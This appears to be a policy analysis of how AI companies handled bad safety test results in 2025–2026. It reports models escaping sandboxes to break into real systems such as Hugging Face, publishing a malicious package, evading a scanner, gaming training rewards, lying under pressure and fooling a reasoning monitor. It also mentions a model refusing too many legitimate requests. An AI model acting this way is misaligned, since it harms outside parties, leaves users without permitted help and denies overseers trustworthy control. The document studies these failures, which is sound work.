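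During the pause, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can stop the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more bad actions than before, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor. It has reported no serious evasion since. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, traced the trouble to the persistence OpenAI had trained into the model. That persistence also made the model useful, so OpenAI had a strong reason to contain it rather than remove it.

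OpenAI did stop, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of Shlegeris's argument. But it gave up relatively little by stopping, because only a limited group inside the company was using the model. The model had also openly described how it was evading the scanner, and it was trying to finish its task, so OpenAI had not caught a schemer in Shlegeris's sense. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug* reported that Anthropic had kept a model in-house after it escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher. Anthropic gave up more by doing this, though the sequence of events does not prove that it kept the model in-house because of the escape.

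Shlegeris estimated that if a company caught a model scheming and kept using it with its existing safeguards, the additional risk would be one to five times the risk it had run before the catch. The company would learn from each attempt it caught how to block the next, and after 10 to 1,000 attempts it could probably train away most of the behaviour. But he would rather use the first few examples to train a separate detector, because a model trained on its own failed escapes might learn to hide later ones better.

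## Models released with no published safety results

Outsiders could argue about Claude Opus 4 because Anthropic had published a long account of its tests, including unflattering results. Many developers publish much less. When a company releases a model without publishing any safety results, outsiders can't tell whether it ignored a bad result, acted on one or never ran the test.

### The SemiAnalysis count

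SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Reuters covered the review in October 2026, and China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises the main figures:

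| What SemiAnalysis found | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for that model | 31 | 3.6% |
| A published safety result by launch (included in the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The other 13 models fall between these groups, presumably because their developers disclosed something about safety but gave no result for that model.

The researchers counted only specific results for a particular version of a model. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), an article in the Russian trade press, explains that these results could concern harmful answers, ways round the model's restrictions, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. Results for sixteen models came out after launch, typically 42 days later and in one case 349 days later. Only four of the nine documents available by launch covered the model's behaviour, so at most four of the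 857 models launched with anything like an alignment result.

Companies that published no safety results may still have tested their models privately. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked institute, has run a safety benchmark since 2024. It tested 15 models from three companies and anonymised most of the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A developer can therefore know its own score without its customers knowing it.

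The method is also strict. The nine companies released about 95 models each, so many must be minor versions, and a developer may have thought one test covered several of them. Without the same count for American companies, the 3.6% can't show how much less Chinese developers publish than American ones.

Some of the nine have recently become more cautious. In August 2026 Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would therefore wait two weeks before publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It used the time to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A test result delayed this release, but only briefly, and the test measured capability rather than alignment.

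In December, DeepSeek published a policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. The policy covers loss of control, cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, and harmful manipulation. MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version of its M4 model after finding that M4 could escape a sandbox and attack the company's own systems. Both changes came too late to be included in the SemiAnalysis count. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reported them for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in presenting them favorably.

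### Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, presenting it as its most capable model yet, but did not publish a model card (Google's name for a system card). On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming". *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) noted that the card was still missing a week later. Google published one later in April.

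In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would report on every major public model more powerful than existing ones, including the safety tests it had run. It made similar promises to the G7 countries and at a summit in Seoul. Google did not tell Fortune whether the British or American government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

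If Google's explanation is true, its executives had test results when they approved the launch, and only the public had to wait for them. But no outsider could challenge those results until people were already using the model. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, blamed growing pressure on AI companies to be first, and said nobody would put a car or plane on the market and look into its safety later. Her explanation is an outsider's, and no one at Google has confirmed it.

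Google has since remained among the companies that disclose most. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute found a substantial gap in safety practice between the top three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and a second group of xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The late card looks like a lapse by a company that usually reports its tests.

### Grok 4 and the cards that followed

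Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report. xAI did not answer when Fortune asked whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities but gave no results, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

Users soon found faults in Grok 4 themselves. It sometimes searched for what Musk had said on a subject when users asked for its opinion. It also searched the internet when asked for its surname, and picked up a meme in which an earlier Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said it had investigated immediately and changed the model's instructions.

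xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, six weeks after the launch, and does include an alignment result. In a test called MASK, researchers ask 1,000 questions in situations where lying would be useful to the model. They ask separately what the model believes, then count how often it contradicts its own beliefs. Grok 4 did so on 43% of the questions, even though xAI had instructed it to be honest. xAI still rated the overall risk from misuse and loss of control as low.

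That result met xAI's own standard for deployment, which was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a forum post that quotes the rule, calls xAI's thresholds "near-meaningless". A model could lie on 499 of the 1,000 questions and still pass, so the test would rarely stop a launch.

Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 to its cloud customers, ran its own tests of the model. On its product page, *Grok 4*, it reports that the model was "less aligned" than others it offered in the same way and had a higher risk of harmful content. Microsoft continued to offer the model after posting this warning.

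xAI, which now trades as SpaceXAI, has published more since then. It issued a card for Grok 4.20 in April 2026 and one for Grok 4.5 that July. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and the card is dated 14 July. The wait was much shorter than for Grok 4, but customers again got the model before the results.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) states that its primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities. One of its first alignment results appears among the coding scores. SpaceXAI checked whether models had done the work they claimed, and Grok 4.5's reports were fully true 84% of the time, compared with 59% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 38% for Z.ai's GLM 5.2. The tests for sycophancy and lying under pressure come at the very end. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has a similar layout, with two behaviour tests near the end of about 40 pages.

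### Meta's position on delay

Meta has promised to hold back dangerous models, but its promise does not clearly cover misaligned ones. In its first Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, Meta promised not to release a model it rated "high" risk until safeguards had reduced the risk, and to stop developing one it rated "critical". The ratings depended on how much the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or a chemical or biological attack, so lying to users would not by itself have earned a model either rating.

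Two months later, Meta's safety report on its Llama 4 models drew criticism for being short and lacking detail, according to Nolan and Kahn. Meta has since updated its framework, as have Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found these documents fuller than before, but criticized them for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Without those, Meta's promise to delay a release depends mainly on how Meta chooses to rate its own model.

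### Why a company might prefer not to test

A company that never runs a test has no embarrassing result that could leak or that it might have to publish or explain in court. A rule that requires companies to publish whatever results they have can therefore discourage testing.

In the first worked example, the sharp test flagged 125 of 1,000 models, or one in eight. After a bad result, launching meant an expected loss of $320 million and a delay cost $200 million, so delaying saved the company $120 million. A one-in-eight chance of saving $120 million makes the test worth $15 million before anyone runs it.

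Now suppose the law requires the company to publish the result, and a bad result would drive away $150 million of business. A one-in-eight chance of that loss has an expected cost of about $19 million, more than the test is worth, so the company is better off not testing even if the test is free.

A close rival makes this worse. When the delay costs $400 million, the company launches whatever the result, so testing saves it nothing, and any expected loss from publishing the result is a reason not to test. If the law requires testing as well as disclosure, the company can't avoid disclosure by skipping the test. It may still choose an easy test or a lenient pass mark, as xAI did with MASK.

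Customers can change this calculation by rewarding good results. In the example, testing would become worthwhile again if a good result brought in a little over $4 million of extra business when there is no close rival, or more than $21 million when there is one. Customers could also treat a lack of published results as a bad sign, which would push companies with good results to publish them. But this works only if customers know that the company ran the test, and they don't know this for most of the 813 releases without published safety results.

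The recent Chinese disclosures are consistent with this argument because they mostly concern capability. When Z.ai warns that its model is unusually good at hacking, it also advertises the model's skill. A company gets no such benefit from announcing that its model lies to customers, unless competing models lie more, as in SpaceXAI's test of false reports. The public will therefore probably learn more from voluntary disclosure about what models can do than about whether they behave as intended.

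### Why publishing the weights raises the stakes

Several of the Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Z.ai cannot withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied, whereas OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days because the model ran on OpenAI's computers.

Later repairs don't reach downloaded copies either. xAI's main safeguard against deception in Grok 4 was an instruction in the system prompt, which the company could rewrite whenever someone found a fault. Anyone running a downloaded model can delete such an instruction, or train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. Downloaded copies also lack the safeguards that run on the developer's servers, such as filters on incoming questions.

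The last test before release therefore matters more for an open-weight model. In the first worked example, a failure cost the company $500 million and a delay cost $200 million, so delaying was worthwhile if the chance of failure was above 40%. If the failure costs twice as much because nobody can recall the model, the threshold falls to 20%. But most of the extra harm may fall on other people, and then the developer's own threshold will hardly change.

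Open weights also let outsiders test a model without the developer's permission. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has independently assessed the capabilities, security and safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Such tests can supply results the developer never published, and evaluators don't need to stay on good terms with the company to run them. But if testing begins only after the weights are out, a bad result comes too late to prevent the release, though it can still warn users and help improve the next model.

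### How silence affects more careful companies

A company considering a delay has to guess what its rivals would do in its position. If they publish no safety results, it can't tell whether they test carefully in private or don't test at all, and it may assume they don't. A company that would gladly wait if its competitors did can't check that they are waiting. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms can sustain restraint less easily when they can hide their progress from each other, and hidden safety results create a similar problem.

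On 6 December 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China, Ma reported. Chinese academics quoted in the same article replied that Americans were using safety as a pretext for blocking Chinese technology. Published test results would give each side evidence to rely on instead of suspicion, though they would not settle the dispute.

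The lack of published results also limits what anyone can conclude about AI developers in general. Nearly all the detailed evidence on how companies treat bad alignment results comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish more than most. Publishing probably makes them more likely to act on a result, because journalists, customers and their own staff can see when they don't. Companies that publish little avoid that pressure, so they may well ignore bad results more often. But any of them could have cancelled a model after a bad test without outsiders knowing.

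## Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Outsiders can judge a company's response to a bad test result more easily if the company promised in advance what it would do. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, partly because its competitors might not pause. Since then it has held back one model, kept another for its own use, and discovered that several of its models had broken into real companies' systems.

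### What the 2023 policy required

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) set out how it would prevent an AI model from directly causing a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels US laboratories use for dangerous germs. Higher levels required stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not provide the protection a model's level required.

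Anthropic placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it had a 50% success rate on tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. If a test gave warning of the next level, Anthropic would take these steps:

1. If the required protection against theft was ready, activate it and continue training.
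2. If not, pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious.
3. If the alarm was false, write better tests and update the policy before resuming.
4. If the alarm was real, resume only once the protection was in place.
5. If the model had already passed the danger level, lock it away at once and consider deleting it.

Anthropic built in a margin so that its tests would trigger before a model became dangerous. It would test a model each time the effective computing power behind it grew fourfold, and it aimed to make the tests trigger at about a sixth of the dangerous level. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 600 units of computing power, the tests should trigger at 100. A model that was tested at 99 units and didn't trigger them would be tested again at 396, well short of 600.

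Anthropic also wrote in the policy that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's proposals, called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

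But the tests that could trigger a pause measured capability. A model that constantly lied to its users would not have triggered a pause unless it could also help with a catastrophic attack or survive on its own. Anthropic's board could also rewrite the policy.

### How the promise worked in practice

Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons requests, but does not list a pause among the policy's successes. Anthropic switched on the level 3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost.

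Anthropic also broke the exact terms of its policy in small ways. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It judged the risk to be minimal and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

The larger problem was deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but said ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. The model had already reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's conclusion about the model's capability rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic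 replaced the policy two weeks after the announcement.

### What changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the most demanding requirements are now in the second group, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one:

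| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument | To delay until its own safety is at least as good |
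| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close behind and careless | No promise to delay |

The policy does not list the last situation, but none of its promises to delay covers it. People who worry about a race usually have this situation in mind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

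The new policy is broader than the 2023 version in one respect. It recommends that developers make a strong case that AI systems with access to sensitive work will not sabotage it, for instance by manipulating how a company trains their successors. As the risk grows, this case would probably include evidence that the models do not tend to deceive people. The policy therefore gives alignment results a clearer role than before, but it requires Anthropic to explain itself after a bad result rather than to stop.

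The explanation appears in a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the report's assessment is adequate. The board and the company's trust must also approve it if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Executives therefore need fewer approvals if they rate the risk as low than if they admit it is high and cite rivals' models to justify going ahead.

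Anthropic later clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the promises do not cover. Outsiders could have caught Anthropic breaking its 2023 promise, but they can hardly show that it failed to consider pausing.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

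Anthropic's main argument was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

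Anthropic also argued that the science of testing was too immature for fixed thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with people took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in. Anthropic added that one company might be unable to achieve some future safeguards, citing a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Governments had moved slowly, and Anthropic hoped that publishing the gaps in its own safety would help to change that.

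Critics reply that a rule that yields to competition fails when it is most needed, since a company with no rivals has little reason to rush. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had talked so much about safety. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* also reports that he blames the companies for the race because they could have pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

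The dispute depends on how much a pause by Anthropic would increase the risk from its rivals, which nobody has measured. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic's models create a 1% risk of catastrophe and those of two rivals create 2% each, or about 5% in total. If Anthropic pauses and the risk from its rivals stays the same, the total falls to about 4%. Anthropic's argument against pausing works only if the pause adds more than half a percentage point to each rival's risk, for example because they lose the benefit of its research or feel less pressure to match its safeguards. That is possible, but the policy includes no estimate. Any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and no company will pause if they all make it.

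Anthropic's argument about thresholds is stronger. A rule that stops training when a test reaches a certain score is only as reliable as the test, and a survey of 16 employees is a poor basis for deciding whether a company should stop. But uncertainty about the danger is also a reason for caution. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to stop while it investigated an alarm, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue, as SUBSAFE does.

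### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow for rivals

Anthropic had made some allowance for competition even before 2026. In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, the company said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent measures. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

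In its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind reasoned that some protections do little for society unless every relevant company adopts them. It therefore described them as recommendations for the industry and said its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar.

OpenAI's clause is the narrowest of these. It lets OpenAI lower its standards only if a rival has already released a dangerous system and OpenAI announces the change, so outsiders would know when competition had changed the rule. Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion, because it did not say how many companies had to hold back, or for how long, before it could do the same. By contrast, Anthropic's 2026 promises to delay apply only if it has evidence that its rivals are far behind or being careful.

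A developer could set such conditions in good faith, since rivals in Fudenberg and Koh's model can restrain each other if neither can hide its progress. But most developers publish too little for Anthropic to gather the "strong evidence" that its policy requires.

### Mythos Preview and the training changes of spring 2026

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after the new policy took effect, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had made a "striking leap" on many tests. According to Gizmodo, the company decided against a general release because it thought the model's hacking ability was too dangerous.

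Anthropic gave up sales of its best model because of the danger of cyberattacks, although its new policy did not require this. The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. The decision is the best evidence that Anthropic's conduct did not simply follow the weaker policy.

But the sacrifice ended nine weeks later, on 9 June, when Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes some risky requests, on topics such as hacking or biology, to a weaker model. Selected partners can use Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model without the restrictions on hacking. Anthropic had found a safeguard that let it sell the model, which the 2023 policy would also have allowed.

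Alignment results had less effect on how Anthropic used Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff used the model heavily, although the company rated the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company also admitted errors in training, monitoring and security that would be unacceptable with a more capable model.

Alignment test results affected how Anthropic trained Mythos Preview. In February, engineers noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and padding its answers with caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company threw away three days of training and resumed from an earlier snapshot. In April it stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month, and found faults in more than 10% of them. Some of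 the faulty tasks rewarded cheating and others were broken.

Anthropic later tested how much such faults matter by training a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. Earlier and publicly available Claude models did not misbehave to the same degree, which suggests that repairing the tasks prevented real harm. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to repair them, because a model that learns to cheat does worse work.

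### The August risk report and Model 2

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. But Anthropic held that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in the report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work four days after the report was published.

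The report itself gave reasons to doubt that Anthropic would always follow its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company ran these exchanges without the filters for eleven months. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for disclosing much that it could have kept quiet, but found its central argument too confident. Anthropic reasoned that a model attempting serious sabotage would probably give itself away at least once, and Zvi pointed out that the company had failed to notice its models hacking real websites.

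He also expects any leading company to change a threshold if its model crosses it harmlessly. He thinks companies should honour their thresholds even then, because they will always find reasons to make an exception when a launch is near. Anthropic had narrowed its threshold for novel biological weapons in May. It said the new wording matched the danger better, which may well be true.

The report also revealed a model that Anthropic called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Employees used both models "heavily" for coding, agentic tasks and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company as saying it has no current plans to release Model 2. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory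 versions that it never meant to sell, and did not cite a test result as a reason for not releasing it.

An unreleased model can still do harm. If Model 2 had a hidden fault, it could pass the fault on through the code it writes or through data that Anthropic uses to train later models. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability, but it continued to use the model. The company's trust could request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

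### The break-ins during tests

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own test records. It eventually found four incidents, the earliest from January, in which a model had entered real systems. The incidents involved four Claude models. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to the company that nothing suggested Anthropic would have caught the incidents on its own.

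All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside company. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, even though it had recognised that the company was real.

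Anthropic publicly withdrew its first explanation of the incidents after further work. On 30 July it had called them closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. That explanation would have reduced the finding to a badly configured test. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic concluded that the models were misaligned. They had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model was more willing to admit that it might do harm, but it generally carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

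The incidents led Anthropic to pause outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly pause its own, and stop the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. During the pause it built a monitor that blocks attempted escapes. By 31 August it had resumed most of the training. Since Anthropic described all this as the past month's work, some training was almost certainly on hold when the company maintained in its risk report that no pause was necessary. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted the contrast with the company's earlier position.

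The incidents did not delay the next release. On 1 September, one day after describing the pauses, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of what it called its most capable model yet. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and customers had complained that Fable 5 refused too many legitimate requests. The new version's safeguards would interrupt medical and biological questions 85% less often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. The safeguards may interrupt less often because they are more accurate, because they are weaker, or both.

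In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, which Anthropic found concerning. The company still had reasons to release Mythos 5.1. It behaved better than the model it replaced, ordinary customers do not ask Claude to carry out cyberattacks, and the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. But one of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

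### Did the weaker rule produce weaker behaviour?

| Case in 2026 | What the result concerned | Effect on release | Effect on internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating in Mythos Preview's training, February | Alignment | None reported | None reported, but Anthropic discarded three days of training |
| Mythos Preview's hacking ability, April | Capability | No general release | None |
| Higher risk rating in the August report | Alignment | None | None |
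| Model 2 | No result cited | No plan to release it, but not because of a stated result | None |
| Break-ins during tests | Alignment | None | Some tests and training paused for weeks |

The only test result known to have kept a model from the public concerned capability. Alignment results changed how Anthropic trained and tested its models, which delayed work by days or weeks, but they stopped no release. Race pressure could produce this pattern, since pausing part of the training sets a developer back less than missing a launch, and rivals may not notice the pause. The pattern could also arise if Anthropic honestly believed that filters and monitors made the models safe enough to sell.

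The change of policy probably doesn't explain the pattern. Under the 2023 thresholds, a model's recklessness or dishonest reasoning would not have stopped its release. The older rule might have affected Mythos Preview, because Anthropic was already struggling to rule out that the weaker Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold for automated research. Crossing it would have required the company to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risks of misalignment, but Anthropic published such an assessment of Mythos Preview anyway.

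The old promise would have mattered most if a model had needed safeguards that Anthropic could not build in time. No such case is publicly known from either period, so nobody can say whether the company would have kept the promise. Its conduct in 2026 shows that it will accept delays of weeks without a rule requiring them. A six-month delay would be much harder to accept if a rival were about to overtake it.

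Anthropic has not said whether its executives had the 30% figure for Mythos 5.1 before they released the model, or whether anyone proposed waiting. It has given METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of the break-ins, but that investigation does not cover the release that followed.

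## OpenAI's Astra models, one delayed and released, one cancelled

In September 2026, an alignment result stopped OpenAI from releasing a model, which is not known to have happened at Anthropic. Over about ten weeks that summer, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, and it delayed its strongest model because of its hacking ability. It then released that model despite an unwelcome alignment result from a British government institute, and cancelled its next model. OpenAI faced much the same competitors throughout, so competition alone can't explain why it released one model and cancelled the other.

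### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into computers, using ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which a model attacks a practice target and retrieves a hidden piece of text called a flag. The testers had asked the models only to complete the exercise, but Axios reported that agents working on difficult problems escaped from their sandbox and compromised parts of Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* counted at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments in three weeks, all while OpenAI had deliberately lowered its safeguards.

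*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) concludes from later tests that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have prevented the breach. If so, the models were more dangerous during testing than they were on sale, because testers turn off safeguards to see what a model can do.

OpenAI immediately stopped using its most capable models in research for any work that could run code or reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could safely resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some of the training for a model called Astra.

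Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. When its long-running model evaded security earlier in the year, the company paused only internal use.

OpenAI gave slightly different accounts of why it acted. On 18 August it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the breach had made them more urgent. On 1 September it wrote that it had paused training after the breach to make its systems more secure. In the second account, the pause was a response to models that had exceeded their permissions, which is an alignment failure. But the failure happened in the real world, so nobody could dismiss it as the product of an artificial scenario.

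### The Critical threshold

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach that level:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, without human help.
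- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when someone gives it only a general goal.

Because it was uncertain, OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Morton Thiokol's managers had instead treated inconclusive evidence about cold seals as a reason to go ahead.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and experts had watched it find and exploit new flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system. Irregular, an outside evaluator, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not successfully attacked any fully hardened target. OpenAI's rating was therefore more severe than this outside test alone would have supported.

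The rating concerned capability, but it also made alignment more important. OpenAI pointed out that a misaligned model this good at hacking could cause serious harm even if no customer wanted it to.

### What the framework required and what OpenAI did

Fortune reported that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development of a model at the Critical level while it worked out further protections. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* described the requirement as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI's response was closer to the second description:

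| What the framework required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Pause or slow development until safeguards are ready | It paused some training for two weeks, non-compliant Astra work from 7 August, and its largest planned training run until 28 August. Smaller runs and compliant work continued. |
| Protect the model during internal use | It encrypted saved versions of the model, isolated risky work, monitored all of Astra's work with tools, and required the model to pass alignment tests before internal use. |
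| Reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently before release | It decided by 1 September that it had done so, and released the model on 3 September. |

OpenAI began to act when a Critical rating was only a possibility, earlier than a strict reading of the rule required. But it never stopped all development, and it confirmed the rating four days after restarting its largest run and two days before the launch. By then it considered the new safeguards sufficient, so the formal rating did not delay anything.

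The largest run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back slowed later models but probably had little effect on the September launch. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much this delayed Astra's release, because the company had not announced a launch date beforehand. OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over "several weeks", and the model came out 27 days after the first warning. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay, which would have made it awkward to reverse.

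The framework was close to binding in this case. OpenAI had published it in 2023, long before any model came near the Critical level, and would have been embarrassed to abandon it within days of a breach. But OpenAI also decided when the safeguards were good enough, and it didn't need any outsider to agree.

### The price of the new safeguards

OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The 20% overhead of its new monitoring applied only to the computing being monitored and varied widely between kinds of work. If half of a company's computing were monitored, for example, the total would rise by about 10%.

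If the monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. As under SUBSAFE, the work stops if evidence is missing. OpenAI applied no such rule when deciding whether to release Astra; executives weighed all the evidence together.

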